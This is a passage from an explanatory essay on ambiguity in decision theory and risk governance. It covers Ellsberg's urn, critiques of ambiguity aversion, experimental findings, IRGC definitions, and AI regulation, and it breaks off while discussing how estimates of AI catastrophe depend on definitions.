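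The weak point is the word "presumably", because the two rejected bets offset each other, so combining them removes the ambiguity that made her reject them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a person to prefer a coin flip between two equally good bets to either bet alone. Raiffa's argument does show that someone free to choose her colour can often remove ambiguity by flipping a coin. If she flips it to decide between black and yellow, her chance of winning is one third however many black balls there are. K. R. W. Brewer replied in 1963 that this works only for people who can bet either on an event or on its opposite. Outside laboratories, people often don't have that choice.

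A stronger case concerns choices made over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, set it out, and the working version of their article, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives the numbers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A choice is rational only if the person still stands by it after someone has explained its consequences to her.
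2. If Ellsberg's choices are rational as single bets, they must remain rational when the same bets are spread over several steps.
3. Spread over several steps, they lead her to let past costs affect her decisions, to choose options that are worse in every state, or to refuse free information.
4. A person who saw herself doing any of these things would be embarrassed.
5. Ellsberg's choices are therefore not rational.

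The examples support the third premise. The first, restated in Ellsberg's colours, starts with a ball that has been drawn but is still hidden. A person can pay 3 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the ball is yellow. She then hears whether it is yellow. If it is not, she bets on red or black for a prize of 10 dollars. Under maxmin expected utility, her four plans have the following values.

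| Plan | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on red | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | $0 |
| Pay $3, then bet on red | $0.33 |
| Pay $3, then bet on black | $3.67 |

If the price is 3 dollars, she should pay and then bet on black. If it is 4 dollars, paying is no longer worthwhile, and her best plan is to keep her money and bet on red. In both cases she reaches the final bet knowing only that the ball is red or black, and the prizes are the same. Yet she chooses black if she has paid and red if she has not, so her choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore.

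She could avoid this by forgetting her plan and judging the final bet afresh. Once she knows the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. She now prefers red, so she abandons the plan she paid 3 dollars for.

If she does not foresee the change of mind, she can lose money for certain. Suppose she can take the bet on red or yellow for free, or pay 10 cents to choose between that bet and one on black or yellow after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays, intending to choose black or yellow. If she then hears that the ball is not yellow, she switches to the bet on red or yellow. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up with what the free bet would have given her, less 10 cents.

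If she does foresee it, she will prefer not to hear about the ball. If she chooses at once, she takes black or yellow, with lowest expected winnings of 6.67 dollars on a 10-dollar prize. If she hears first, she knows she will switch to red, which leaves her with red or yellow. Before she hears, the lowest expected winnings from that bet are 3.33 dollars. By her own rule, she should be willing to pay up to a third of the prize, about 3.33 dollars, to avoid hearing about the ball.

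Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why so many people make Ellsberg's choices if these are mistakes. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet whose odds are unknown can often influence the odds, so it is sensible to be wary. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can alter the urn.

### Keeping two principles out of three

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, the co-author of the survey with Machina, replied to the article. In Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, the central point is that a theory of choice over time can fully have only two of the following:

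- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity;
- dynamic consistency, meaning that a person carries out the plan she judged best at the start;
- consequentialism, meaning that she decides at each step by looking only at what can still happen.

Expected utility theory satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency because of the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's choices violate that principle, so anyone who accepts those choices has to relax some requirement. If the woman sticks to her plan and bets on black, she gives up consequentialism, and if she switches to red, she gives up dynamic consistency.

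Siniscalchi defends only some ways of doing this. He agrees that it is irrational to choose an option that is worse in every state, and he has misgivings about giving up consequentialism. In Eran Hanany and Klibanoff's theory, which gives it up, the person who has paid 3 dollars stays consistent by ignoring every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, though nothing she has learned rules those urns out. Siniscalchi mainly defends the person who foresees her change of mind and declines the information. He argues that she does not dislike information as such, because hearing about the ball would do her no harm if she could bind herself to her plan. She gives up information to gain commitment, much as an investor who dislikes risk may still buy a risky share for its higher return. In other problems the information is valuable enough that she accepts it even though she cannot commit herself.

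Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the comparison with commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes can't reason away his craving, whereas a person can change how she handles uncertainty when she sees the consequences. Siniscalchi replies that she has already had the chance to reconsider. If she has thought about it and kept her preferences, he argues, theorists who call them embarrassing are only reporting their own tastes.

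Both sides accept the first premise, so they are arguing about the fourth, which is partly a question of fact. Some of Ellsberg's colleagues stood by their answers after reflection, which is some evidence against the fourth premise, but he asked them about single bets, not about paying to remain ignorant. The examples do not refute ambiguity aversion by logic alone, since they follow from rejecting the sure-thing principle, which defenders of ambiguity aversion already do. They do make the consequences of rejecting it much easier to see. An adviser who recommended ignoring a free and reliable test, for fear of how she would react to the result, would need to justify that advice.

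### Caution without a new rule

Soares objects instead that ordinary expected utility already provides whatever is sensible in ambiguity aversion. In the first post of his series, published under the name So8res, a friend he calls Sir Percy thinks that the probability of heads on a certain coin is between 0.4 and 0.6. Sir Percy can pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns 1.10 dollars on heads, or the same for tails. If a ticket's side of the coin has a probability of 0.4, the ticket loses 6 cents on average, so he refuses either ticket when it is offered alone. He gladly buys the pair for a certain profit of 10 cents. Someone who maximizes expected money would accept at least one of the tickets on its own, whatever single probability they assigned to heads, because at least one always makes a profit on average.

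According to So8res, much apparent ambiguity aversion comes from suspicion or from dislike of loss. A bookmaker who offers even odds on Zara may know that she is the weaker player, so the offer is evidence that she is. A person may refuse to stake a million dollars on either side of a coin, yet accept both bets together, because losing that much would ruin her. A bettor can express suspicion in her probabilities and dislike of loss in her utilities. These explanations fit many real choices well, but they do not cover Sir Percy's 50-cent tickets or Ellsberg's urn, where nobody is cheating and there are only two prizes.

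For the remaining cases, Soares argues that the rule itself is unreasonable. A person who follows it acts as though an enemy will settle every unknown against her after she has placed her bet. Soares overstates the problem in saying that she must go on doing so however well things turn out, because favourable evidence can remove the worst priors from her set. But she still judges each bet by the worst prior that remains, and a badly chosen set can have absurd results. Suppose the tennis match is over and you do not know who won. One might say that the right probability for "Anabel won" is now either 0 or 1. If those are your two priors, you will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one. Defenders can reply that the set should contain the probabilities your present evidence leaves open, not those you would hold after learning the result. That restriction is sensible,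 but the rule does not include it, so the person using the rule has to supply it.

### Whether one probability claims too much

Soares advises choosing the most accurate probability you can, however unsure of it you feel, because you have to act on something. The main reply is that a single figure can imply knowledge nobody has. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, give the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They plot twenty published probability distributions for it, all from respectable research groups, and some differ greatly. To calculate expected utility, an economist has to merge them into one.

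Merging estimates into one probability distribution works well for opinion polls, where analysts can weight each pollster by its record. Climate models, however, share data and equations, so their estimates are not independent. Models of the economic damage from warming have hardly any relevant record, because the world has warmed only slightly since industrialization. Heal and Millner conclude that forcing everything into one distribution "does violence to the available data", because it mixes measured probabilities with largely arbitrary judgements about how to combine them.

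This is a good argument for keeping a set of priors, but not yet for ambiguity aversion, because someone can have imprecise beliefs without disliking imprecision. *Should you go with your best guess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends imprecise beliefs and discusses a rule called maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in her set. Red beats black if there are fewer than 30 black balls and loses if there are more, so she has no preference between them. She isn't indifferent either, because adding a dollar to the prize for red would still not make her prefer it.

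Maximality therefore permits Ellsberg's choices without recommending them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude theories of incomplete preference, such as maximality, from their criticism. However, maximality can leave a person with several permissible options and no advice about which to take, so someone facing a deadline may find it honest but unhelpful.

### What people do in experiments

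Ellsberg reported thought experiments and informal answers, but later researchers tested his predictions under controlled conditions. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the number of balls of the known colour in a 100-ball urn from 20 to 50. As Machina and Siniscalchi report, people made the inconsistent pair of choices most often when the known share was 33 per cent, close to Ellsberg's figure. Researchers have found aversion to unknown probabilities among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students.

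The aversion depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked Stanford students how much they would pay for a ticket that won 100 dollars if they correctly guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag had 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other had 100 red and black chips in an unknown mixture. Students who priced both tickets offered about 24 dollars for the known bag and 15 for the unknown one. When separate groups priced one bag each, both groups offered about 18 dollars. Fox and Tversky called this effect comparative ignorance, meaning that people value an uncertain bet less when a comparison reminds them of what they don't know.

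Later studies found that separate pricing reduces the aversion substantially but does not always remove it. Borozan and colleagues conclude from this research that the comparison works mainly by making the known bet look better. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* offers a possible mechanism. In its model, a gamble draws attention to unanswered questions, and people avoid the gamble if those questions are unpleasant to think about but may seek it out if they are pleasant.

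Comparative ignorance makes it harder to defend the aversion as a rational response to poor information, because subjects knew equally little about the second bag in both conditions. A 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy raises a similar problem. Besides the usual two urns, he used one whose composition was drawn at random, with every mixture equally likely, and one that was equally likely to be all red or all black. Both added urns give a known one-half chance of drawing either colour. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, subjects who combined these two-stage probabilities correctly were typically ambiguity neutral. The common dislike of Ellsberg's urn may therefore come partly from difficulty with complicated probabilities. Uzi Segal, who modelled the urn as a two-stage lottery, would answer that people are not obliged to merge the stages.

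Borozan and colleagues report that people become more averse to ambiguity when others watch them choose, but that in one study, groups whose members had mixed attitudes tended towards ambiguity neutrality. A committee's attitude may therefore differ from that of most of its members.

### Unlikely gains and unlikely catastrophes

People in these experiments sometimes avoid ambiguity and sometimes seek it, depending on whether they stand to gain or lose and how likely that is. In his thesis, Ellsberg imagined an urn with ten balls of each of ten colours, and another with 100 balls of those colours in unknown numbers. He expected most people to prefer the first urn if they won on every colour but one. If they won on only one colour, he thought that many would prefer the second urn, because their chance of winning might be much higher than 10 per cent. Later experiments broadly confirmed this,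 and found the reverse pattern for losses.

| | Low probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Often ambiguity seeking | Usually ambiguity averse |
| Loss | Usually ambiguity averse | Often ambiguity seeking |

Machina and Siniscalchi describe several studies on losses. Barbara Kahn and Rakesh Sarin found that people disliked ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss, but liked ambiguity about a small chance of escaping one. W. Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson found that aversion changed to ambiguity seeking at a probability of about one half. When Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance, both buyers and sellers were averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, and this aversion weakened as the losses became more likely. The pattern is not universal, and one group of researchers found no correlation between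 a person's aversion to ambiguity about gains and her aversion to ambiguity about losses. Maxmin expected utility does not describe the ambiguity seeking, because it always favours the known probability in cases like these.

An unlikely catastrophe belongs in the lower left of the table, so the findings on hopeful gamblers do not apply to it. But a new technology may carry small, unknown chances of both great benefit and disaster. The same person could then be ambiguity seeking about the benefit and ambiguity averse about the disaster, so describing her with a single attitude would be misleading. Experimenters cannot impose a catastrophe on volunteers, so the evidence is limited to modest stakes and hypothetical policies. One study with real losses found stronger aversion when subjects' liability was unlimited, which suggests that small stakes may understate the effect.

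There is also an arithmetical reason to separate belief from attitude. A very small probability leaves much more room for error above it than below it. Suppose one credible estimate puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. The table shows the probability that each approach would in effect use for the decision.

| Approach | Effective probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
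| Expected utility, with 1% confidence in the higher estimate | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected utility, with 50% confidence in the higher estimate | About 1 in 200 |
| Weighted rule, α = 2/3 | About 1 in 150 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 1 in 100 |

A person who is neutral towards ambiguity and thinks the two estimates equally credible acts on a figure fifty times the lower one. Replacing her rule with maxmin expected utility would only double that figure, whereas reducing her confidence in the higher estimate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would divide the original figure by about 25. If she calls for great caution, she may do so because she takes the higher estimate seriously, which does not require ambiguity aversion.

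## Ambiguity as contested meaning and values

Writers on risk governance use "ambiguity" to mean disagreement about meaning and values, which can persist even when experts agree on the probabilities. Suppose that the experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 came to agree on 1 in 1,000. With only one prior left, maxmin expected utility and the other rules for unknown probabilities would give the same advice as ordinary expected utility. People could still disagree about whether that chance is acceptable, who should bear it, and what counts as a catastrophe.

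### The definition and where it came from

In risk governance, ambiguity means that there is more than one legitimate viewpoint for evaluating the outcomes of a decision and judging whether a risk is tolerable or acceptable. Not every disagreement counts as ambiguity, because the viewpoints must be legitimate. A cigarette manufacturer who denies that smoking causes cancer is rejecting the evidence rather than interpreting it differently. The definition does not specify how to recognize a legitimate viewpoint in harder cases, or who should decide.

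The definition depends on a broad idea of risk. In *White Paper on Risk Governance*, which reprints the main text of the 2005 white paper, Renn (2008) defines a risk as an uncertain consequence of an event or activity "with respect to something that humans value". Renn adds that one person may see a risk where another sees an act of God and a third sees an opportunity. On this view, people's values affect whether they consider something a risk, even before anyone estimates its size.

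This use of "ambiguity" is older than the 2005 white paper, which some governance writers credit with coining it. Johansen and Rausand describe a 2002 article in which Andreas Klinke and Renn distinguished ambiguity from complexity, where a risk is difficult but possible to assess, and from uncertainty, where scientific knowledge is insufficient. Klinke and Renn thought that nobody could assess an ambiguous risk objectively, so more people should take part in decisions about it. The white paper cites a 2003 chapter by Stirling for its account of ambiguity. Its own contribution seems to have been to divide ambiguity into interpretative and normative kinds, a distinction Johansen and Rausand credit to the council.

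### Interpretative and normative ambiguity

In interpretative ambiguity, people accept a result but disagree about what it means. The white paper gives the example of a finding that brain activity increases under electromagnetic radiation. One scientist regards the increase as damage to health, while another regards it as a normal, harmless bodily response.

Normative ambiguity, or disagreement about what is tolerable, can concern ethics, quality of life, or the distribution of risks and benefits. The standard example is passive smoking. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later chapter on the council's framework, describes it as low in complexity and uncertainty but high in ambiguity. People who agree that second-hand smoke causes disease can still disagree about whether a government should ban smoking in bars, because a ban protects staff but restricts owners and smokers.

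The same chapter uses the health risks of smoking as its example of a simple risk, one with little complexity, uncertainty or ambiguity. Yet active and passive smoking involve much the same smoke and many of the same diseases, so the chemistry doesn't explain why one is more controversial than the other. The difference is that smokers choose the risk and get whatever pleasure comes with it, while bar staff who breathe their smoke get only the risk.

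Other examples of normative ambiguity in the chapter are congestion charges, zoning laws for disaster-prone areas, and the busing of schoolchildren from different social classes. These are policies rather than hazards, and people object to them mainly because of who gains and who loses.

### Why more knowledge may not help

According to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, better data may reduce scientific uncertainty, but more knowledge does not necessarily lessen ambiguity. Knowledge can still help, because interpretative ambiguity often concerns an early sign of possible harm, and later evidence can show whether the harm follows. For example, if a second study found that people with increased brain activity also had worse memories, most scientists who had called the increase harmless would probably change their minds.

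Normative ambiguity is harder to resolve with evidence. A government with a more exact count of illnesses among bar staff would still have to decide how to weigh the staff's health against the freedom of owners and smokers. As in the umbrella case, though, a high or low enough count could lead both sides to support the same policy.

New knowledge can also create ambiguity. Suppose the residents of a city support a congestion charge because it would shorten the average journey. A study then shows that wealthy drivers would get most of the time savings, while poorer drivers would have to switch to slower buses. The residents may now disagree about whether the charge is fair.

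### Stirling's four conditions

Stirling's grid of risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance explains why these disputes fall outside ordinary risk assessment. Stirling points out in *Politics in the language of uncertainty* that a risk calculation needs a set of possibilities and a probability for each. Under ambiguity, the problem is with the possibilities, because people with different values sort and rank benefits and harms differently. The table applies the grid to a nuclear reactor.

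| Condition | Probabilities | Possibilities | A question about the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Agreed | How often will a well-tested type of pump fail? |
| Uncertainty | Problematic | Agreed | How likely is a meltdown? |
| Ambiguity | Known | Problematic | Is leaving radioactive waste to later generations a manageable cost or an injustice? |
| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | What could go wrong that nobody has thought of? |

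Stirling's example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons, which people thought were safe until scientists found that they were helping to create a hole in the ozone layer. Neither a debate about values nor a more careful estimate of the harms already identified would have revealed this beforehand.

Stirling's notion of ambiguity is wider than the white paper's because it also includes questions of fairness, which he says the formal calculation of risk leaves out entirely, and questions about which alternatives to consider. For example, an assessment might estimate a reactor's dangers correctly, but critics could still object that nobody compared the reactor with a wind farm. They would be disputing the choice of options rather than the interpretation of a result.

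Nuclear accidents are Stirling's main example of uncertainty. Models used in regulation suggested that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years on average. After releases from one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, he estimates that the actual rate is more than once in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means one such release about every ten years, rather than every 2,500 years as the models implied.

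*Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, however, suggests nuclear energy as an example of high complexity and high ambiguity with "relatively little uncertainty". This may mean that scientists understand reactors and radiation well, but it is hard to reconcile with Stirling's figures if it refers to the frequency of accidents. So writers who share the governance notion of ambiguity can still disagree about which condition a technology is in.

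The accident rate also depends on whether one counts accidents or the reactors involved. Four releases at a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years imply about 16,000 reactor-years of operation. The three Fukushima reactors failed after the same tsunami, so counting accidents rather than reactors gives two events and a rate of one per 8,000 reactor-years. Neither count is a mistake. Evacuation planners might prefer to count accidents, while people comparing reactor designs might prefer to count reactors.

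Officials have an incentive to overlook such problems. Stirling (2018) argues in *Uncertainty* that political pressure to justify decisions leads people to present all environmental dilemmas as precisely calculable risks. He uses "incertitude" to cover all four conditions because analysts so often label risk figures "uncertainty".

### The response assigned to each condition

The council's framework classifies risk problems as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous and recommends a different approach to each. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* summarizes the four approaches, which it credits to Terje Aven and Renn. The table combines these approaches with the examples in *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*.

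| Problem | Example | Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Known health risks of smoking | Linear | Agencies apply routine procedures |
| Complex | Failure of an electricity grid | Informed | Experts gather more knowledge about the risk |
| Uncertain | New forms of international terrorism | Precautionary | Authorities accept that some uncertainty will remain and prepare for it |
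| Ambiguous | Long-term effects and ethical acceptability of nanotechnology | Discursive | The parties hold a dialogue to build consensus and resolve differences in values |

The framework thus assigns precaution to uncertainty and discourse to ambiguity. An authority that can't tell how likely a harm is can still limit how many people are exposed to it, or keep its decision reversible. Such measures do little to settle a dispute about fairness. People who object to a waste site because their town already has two others need a chance to argue about where the waste should go, since a thicker wall around the site wouldn't address their objection.

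Most risks fall into more than one of these categories. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* suggests that information technology in "smart" cities is high in complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, in which case it would call for expertise, precaution and discourse. Florin and Bürkler (2017) still use the categories in *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*, which offers guidance for situations of high complexity, uncertainty or ambiguity.

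A decision theorist with a set of priors could easily use the wrong row of the table. She would look under "ambiguous", where the recommendation is a dialogue about values, but her problem fits the "uncertain" row, where the recommendation is precaution.

The framework also requires someone to classify the risk before choosing a strategy, and the parties may have reasons to prefer one classification. A company that wants to deal only with experts will tend to call a dispute complex, while its opponents, who want a say in the decision, will tend to call it ambiguous.

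### Where the notion drifts towards probabilities

The white paper is not always consistent about interpretative ambiguity. It defines the term as different interpretations of an identical assessment result, but later describes it as "ambiguity on evidence", which suggests instead that the evidence itself is in dispute.

Suppose ten studies examine whether a food supplement damages the liver, and four find damage while six do not. One expert trusts the four and puts the chance of damage at 20 per cent, while another trusts the six and puts it at 1 per cent. This is both ambiguity on evidence and ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Under the white paper's original definition, it would be ambiguity only if the experts agreed on the findings but disagreed about something else, such as whether a slight rise in liver enzymes counts as damage.

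The two disputes need different remedies. A larger and better study could bring the estimates of 1 and 20 per cent closer together. If the experts agree on the enzyme levels, measuring them in a larger study would only confirm what they already accept. They need to decide what they mean by damage, or find out whether the rise leads to an illness that both would recognize.

An example often used to illustrate the framework has the same problem. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* lists exposure to low doses of radiation as a case of high interpretative ambiguity. Scientists argue about whether small changes in cells are harmful, but they also argue about whether very low doses cause any cancers at all, which is a question about probabilities. The chapter also mentions the interpretation of "ambiguous results" as a source of scientific uncertainty, even though it treats ambiguity and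 uncertainty as distinct.

The white paper's references do not clear up the confusion, because it cites Stirling's 2003 chapter for both senses of "ambiguity". Writers can easily avoid the problem by using "interpretative ambiguity" only where the parties accept the same result. The supplement studies would then be a case of ambiguity about probabilities, while the dispute over enzymes would remain one about meaning.

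### Johansen and Rausand's objections

Johansen and Rausand criticize the governance notion of ambiguity from the standpoint of engineers who carry out risk assessments. They quote Stirling's remark that ambiguity involves "contradictory certainties", which no single picture of a risk can capture. They argue that this implies other risks do have a single objective description. Many risk researchers deny this, because every risk assessment depends on the analyst's knowledge and judgement.

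Defenders can reply that the governance writers also deny that a risk has only one correct description. Renn calls risks "mental 'constructions'" that people create and select, though experience of actual harm connects them to reality. Stirling describes uncertainty as a state of knowledge, not a condition of the world. For a risk to be unambiguous, the parties need only accept the same description of it, whether or not other descriptions are also correct. On this view, a risk can become ambiguous simply because a new group joins the discussion and objects. That may sound odd to an engineer, but the governance writers probably intend it.

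Johansen and Rausand also object that the concepts of interpretative and normative ambiguity are vague and hard to separate, since each can cause the other. A parent who dislikes having a mobile phone mast near a school may be quicker to regard increased brain activity as harmful. They add that people can disguise a conflict over values as a conflict over facts. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* largely agrees, attributing many differences in interpretation to differences in values and interests. Defenders of the distinction can point to clear cases such as passive smoking, where people agree about the harm but disagree about whether to allow it. Such cases don't help an official decide whether the parent's objection is interpretative or normative.

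A further objection concerns tolerability. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on what else people want from the decision, so Johansen and Rausand think that disagreement about it is really uncertainty about which option to choose, which they regard as a wider problem than ambiguity. The framework partly separates judging tolerability from choosing an option. It places acceptable risks in a green area, tolerable risks that need reducing in an amber one, and intolerable risks in a red one. Two people can therefore agree that a chemical plant belongs in the amber area but disagree about which safety measures to install. However, the framework also defines the amber area as where the benefits are worth the risk. Nobody can judge that without knowing the benefits and whether there is a safer way to get them, so the objection is at least partly right.

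Johansen and Rausand think the notion's greatest limitation is that it covers only disputes over the results of an assessment. Disagreement often begins earlier, when people decide what to assess. The framework does have a stage for this decision, called preassessment. For genetically modified crops, analysts must decide whether to study only health and the environment, or also the concentration of economic power and farmers' dependence on large suppliers. The objection is therefore valid for the white paper's definition, but not for its whole procedure.

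One could widen the definition to match the procedure, as *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* does when it says that ambiguity emerges where people cannot agree on the "values, priorities, assumptions, or boundaries" that define the possible outcomes. But if "assumptions" includes an assumption about how often a valve fails, the definition again covers disputes about probabilities. Defenders of the definition would do better to include disputes over which harms and options to examine, and to leave out disputes over how likely the harms are.

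### Fundamental rights and the EU's AI Act

The governance notion fits some problems in AI regulation very well. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, applied it to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and took into account risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. (The EU adopted an amended version of the Act in 2024.)

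To prevent rights violations, a regulator needs criteria for recognizing them in advance. Orwat and colleagues point out that much of the existing law was designed for judges, who interpret it after the event and in light of a particular case. Such law is hard to turn into general standards. Orwat and colleagues examine four rights and values that people can interpret in several ways.

Orwat and colleagues' first example is human dignity. European and German law treat it as inviolable, and one established interpretation forbids treating a person as a mere object for other people's purposes. A system that scores job applicants by comparing them with statistical groups might do this, since it ignores what is unique about each applicant. But Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has worked out which features show that such scoring violates dignity. They also note that combined personality profiles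 are already common in business and government, so society has to decide when a profile becomes too comprehensive.

German courts derive the right to informational self-determination from dignity and the free development of personality. Many people understand it as control over one's own data. On another interpretation, it protects a person's freedom to form her own identity and to act without worrying about how others will use what they know about her. Suppose a woman consents to a company's use of her data, and the company then uses her profile to decide which jobs and political messages she sees. She exercised control over her data by consenting, so the company may not have violated her right on the first interpretation, but it may well have done so on the second.

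Technical measures of privacy also involve this choice. Orwat and colleagues argue that measures such as differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person, treat privacy as secrecy or anonymity. A company could therefore score very well on such a measure and still use its system to restrict people's opportunities.

The problem is easiest to see with discrimination, because researchers have proposed numerical measures of fairness that rest on different ideas of justice. Suppose a bank's system assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and the system approves 48 of them, along with 4 of the 40 who would not repay. In group B, 30 would repay, and the system approves 24 of them, along with 7 of the 70 who would not. The table applies three of the measures that Orwat and colleagues mention.

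| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Fair by this measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 52% | 31% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Treatment equality | Wrong refusals for each wrong approval | 3.0 | 0.9 | No |

This example has no unknown probabilities, and everyone can accept every figure. Whether the system discriminates depends on which measure they think expresses fairness. An applicant from group B might reject all three measures because she thinks the bank should judge her by her own record, not other people's. Orwat and colleagues describe a Finnish case in which a tribunal took a similar view. It prohibited a lender from relying solely on protected characteristics in automated credit decisions and criticized the use of statistics about other people to judge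 an individual's creditworthiness.

The last example is the common good. European strategy papers say that AI should contribute to it, but Orwat and colleagues call it one of the most contested and vague of all concepts. A vague standard is hard to interpret at all, whereas an ambiguous one has several interpretations that people can state and defend. The fairness measures are clearly ambiguous. The common good, and perhaps dignity as a standard for scoring systems, may be closer to vague. If so, somebody has to work out the rival interpretations before the parties can debate them.

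Some of this openness is useful, because courts need room to apply old rights to new technology. But somebody must choose an interpretation whenever a system goes into use, and that choice affects everyone the system assesses. Under the proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would have checked for themselves whether they met the Act's requirements. Orwat and colleagues warn that these choices of interpretation may lack democratic legitimacy and call for scientific and political debate about them. In the loan example, a bank free to choose its own measure could report equal opportunity for both groups without changing any decisions.

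## Tests that tell the two apart, and hard cases

Most real disputes involve both unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urn, and disputed values, as in the bank's loan figures, though each of those examples involves only one. Separating the two takes exact definitions of both kinds of ambiguity and some questions to ask the people involved.

### The formal contrast

Suppose people can describe possible events in enough detail that nobody would later dispute which one had occurred, as in "brain activity rises by 5 per cent". They then group these events under headings such as "harm" and "no harm", and assign a value to each heading. Each kind of ambiguity leaves a different part of the expected utility calculation unspecified.

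| | Grouping of events | Probabilities of the detailed events | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity about probabilities | One | Many | One |
| Interpretative ambiguity | Many | One | One for each heading |
| Normative ambiguity | One | One | Many |

Both kinds of ambiguity can produce the same range of expected utilities. Suppose a new chemical brings a benefit of 10 but may cause a harm. If everyone values the harm at −400 but its probability is anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent, the expected utility of approving the chemical is between −10 and 6. If everyone accepts a probability of 2 per cent but the parties value the harm at anything from −200 to −1,000, the range is the same. Someone who sees only this range can't tell which kind of ambiguity produced it. Toxicologists could narrow the range of probabilities by studying the chemical for longer, but that would not settle how much weight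 the parties should give the harm.

### Four tests

The table applies four questions to the urn and to the dispute over smoking in bars.

| Question | The urn | Smoking in bars |
|---|---|---|
| Would learning the true probability end the dispute? | Yes. Anyone who knows the number of black balls can see which bet is better. | Not in general. An exact count of illnesses does not show how to weigh them against freedom. |
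| Can one person alone be in this condition? | Yes. Ellsberg's bettor is alone. | Usually several people disagree, but one person can be torn. |
| Does the dispute survive when everyone accepts one number? | No. If all accept one third for black, red and black are equally good bets. | Yes. Owners and staff can accept the same count. |
| Does it concern what happens, or what it is called and how bad it is? | What happens, namely which colour comes out. | How bad the illness is compared with a ban, and who should bear the cost. |

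A high or low enough probability can end a dispute about values by accident, as with the two walkers and their umbrellas. A better test is whether the parties would still disagree at even one plausible probability.

It is unclear what the "true" probability of an event that has never happened would be. Asking people to assume a probability avoids this problem. A committee chair could ask each member what they would do if the probability of harm were 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. If their answers match at every figure, the members disagree only about the probability, or about how to act without one.

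The question about one person is the weakest of the four, because members of a group can disagree about probabilities alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for predictions about AI. One question was whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Across all the questions, uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

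### A person torn between her own values

A health minister may believe both that adults should be free to smoke together and that nobody should have to breathe smoke to earn a living. She knows how many bar staff fall ill but still can't decide. The organisational theorist James March counted such cases as ambiguity. Johansen and Rausand think that a decision-maker acting for herself and others is in the same position whether the rival interpretations are her own or other people's.

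The minister is alone, like Ellsberg's bettor, but by the other three tests her case is one of ambiguity about meaning and values. More data on illness would not help her, her difficulty remains when she accepts a single number, and the difficulty is about how bad things are.

One might object that she is unsure of the probability that freedom matters more than health, and some philosophers do treat moral doubt this way. But this probability concerns which values are right, so it cannot be found by counting sick bar staff. If she says she is "60 per cent sure", an adviser should ask what she is sure of before sending her more medical statistics.

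### One word, several catastrophes

Different estimates of an AI risk can come from different definitions, and estimates that look the same may refer to different events. In September 2026 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, published its newest survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median answer as 10 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the median a year earlier was 5 per cent. Also in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction alone from AI at more than 10 per cent.

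Both figures are "about 10 per cent", but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers extinction alone, within the next decade, while the survey question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his deadline correctly in the article, but its summary changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would bring the date forward by about six years.

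*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why such differences matter. Human populations are scattered, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would therefore need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. So the collapse of civilization does not imply extinction, and their probabilities may differ greatly.

Suppose everybody accepts the following made-up probabilities for this century.

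| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Every human dies | 1% |
| Humans survive but permanently lose control of their future | 3% |
| Civilization collapses and later recovers | 6% |
| None of these | 90% |

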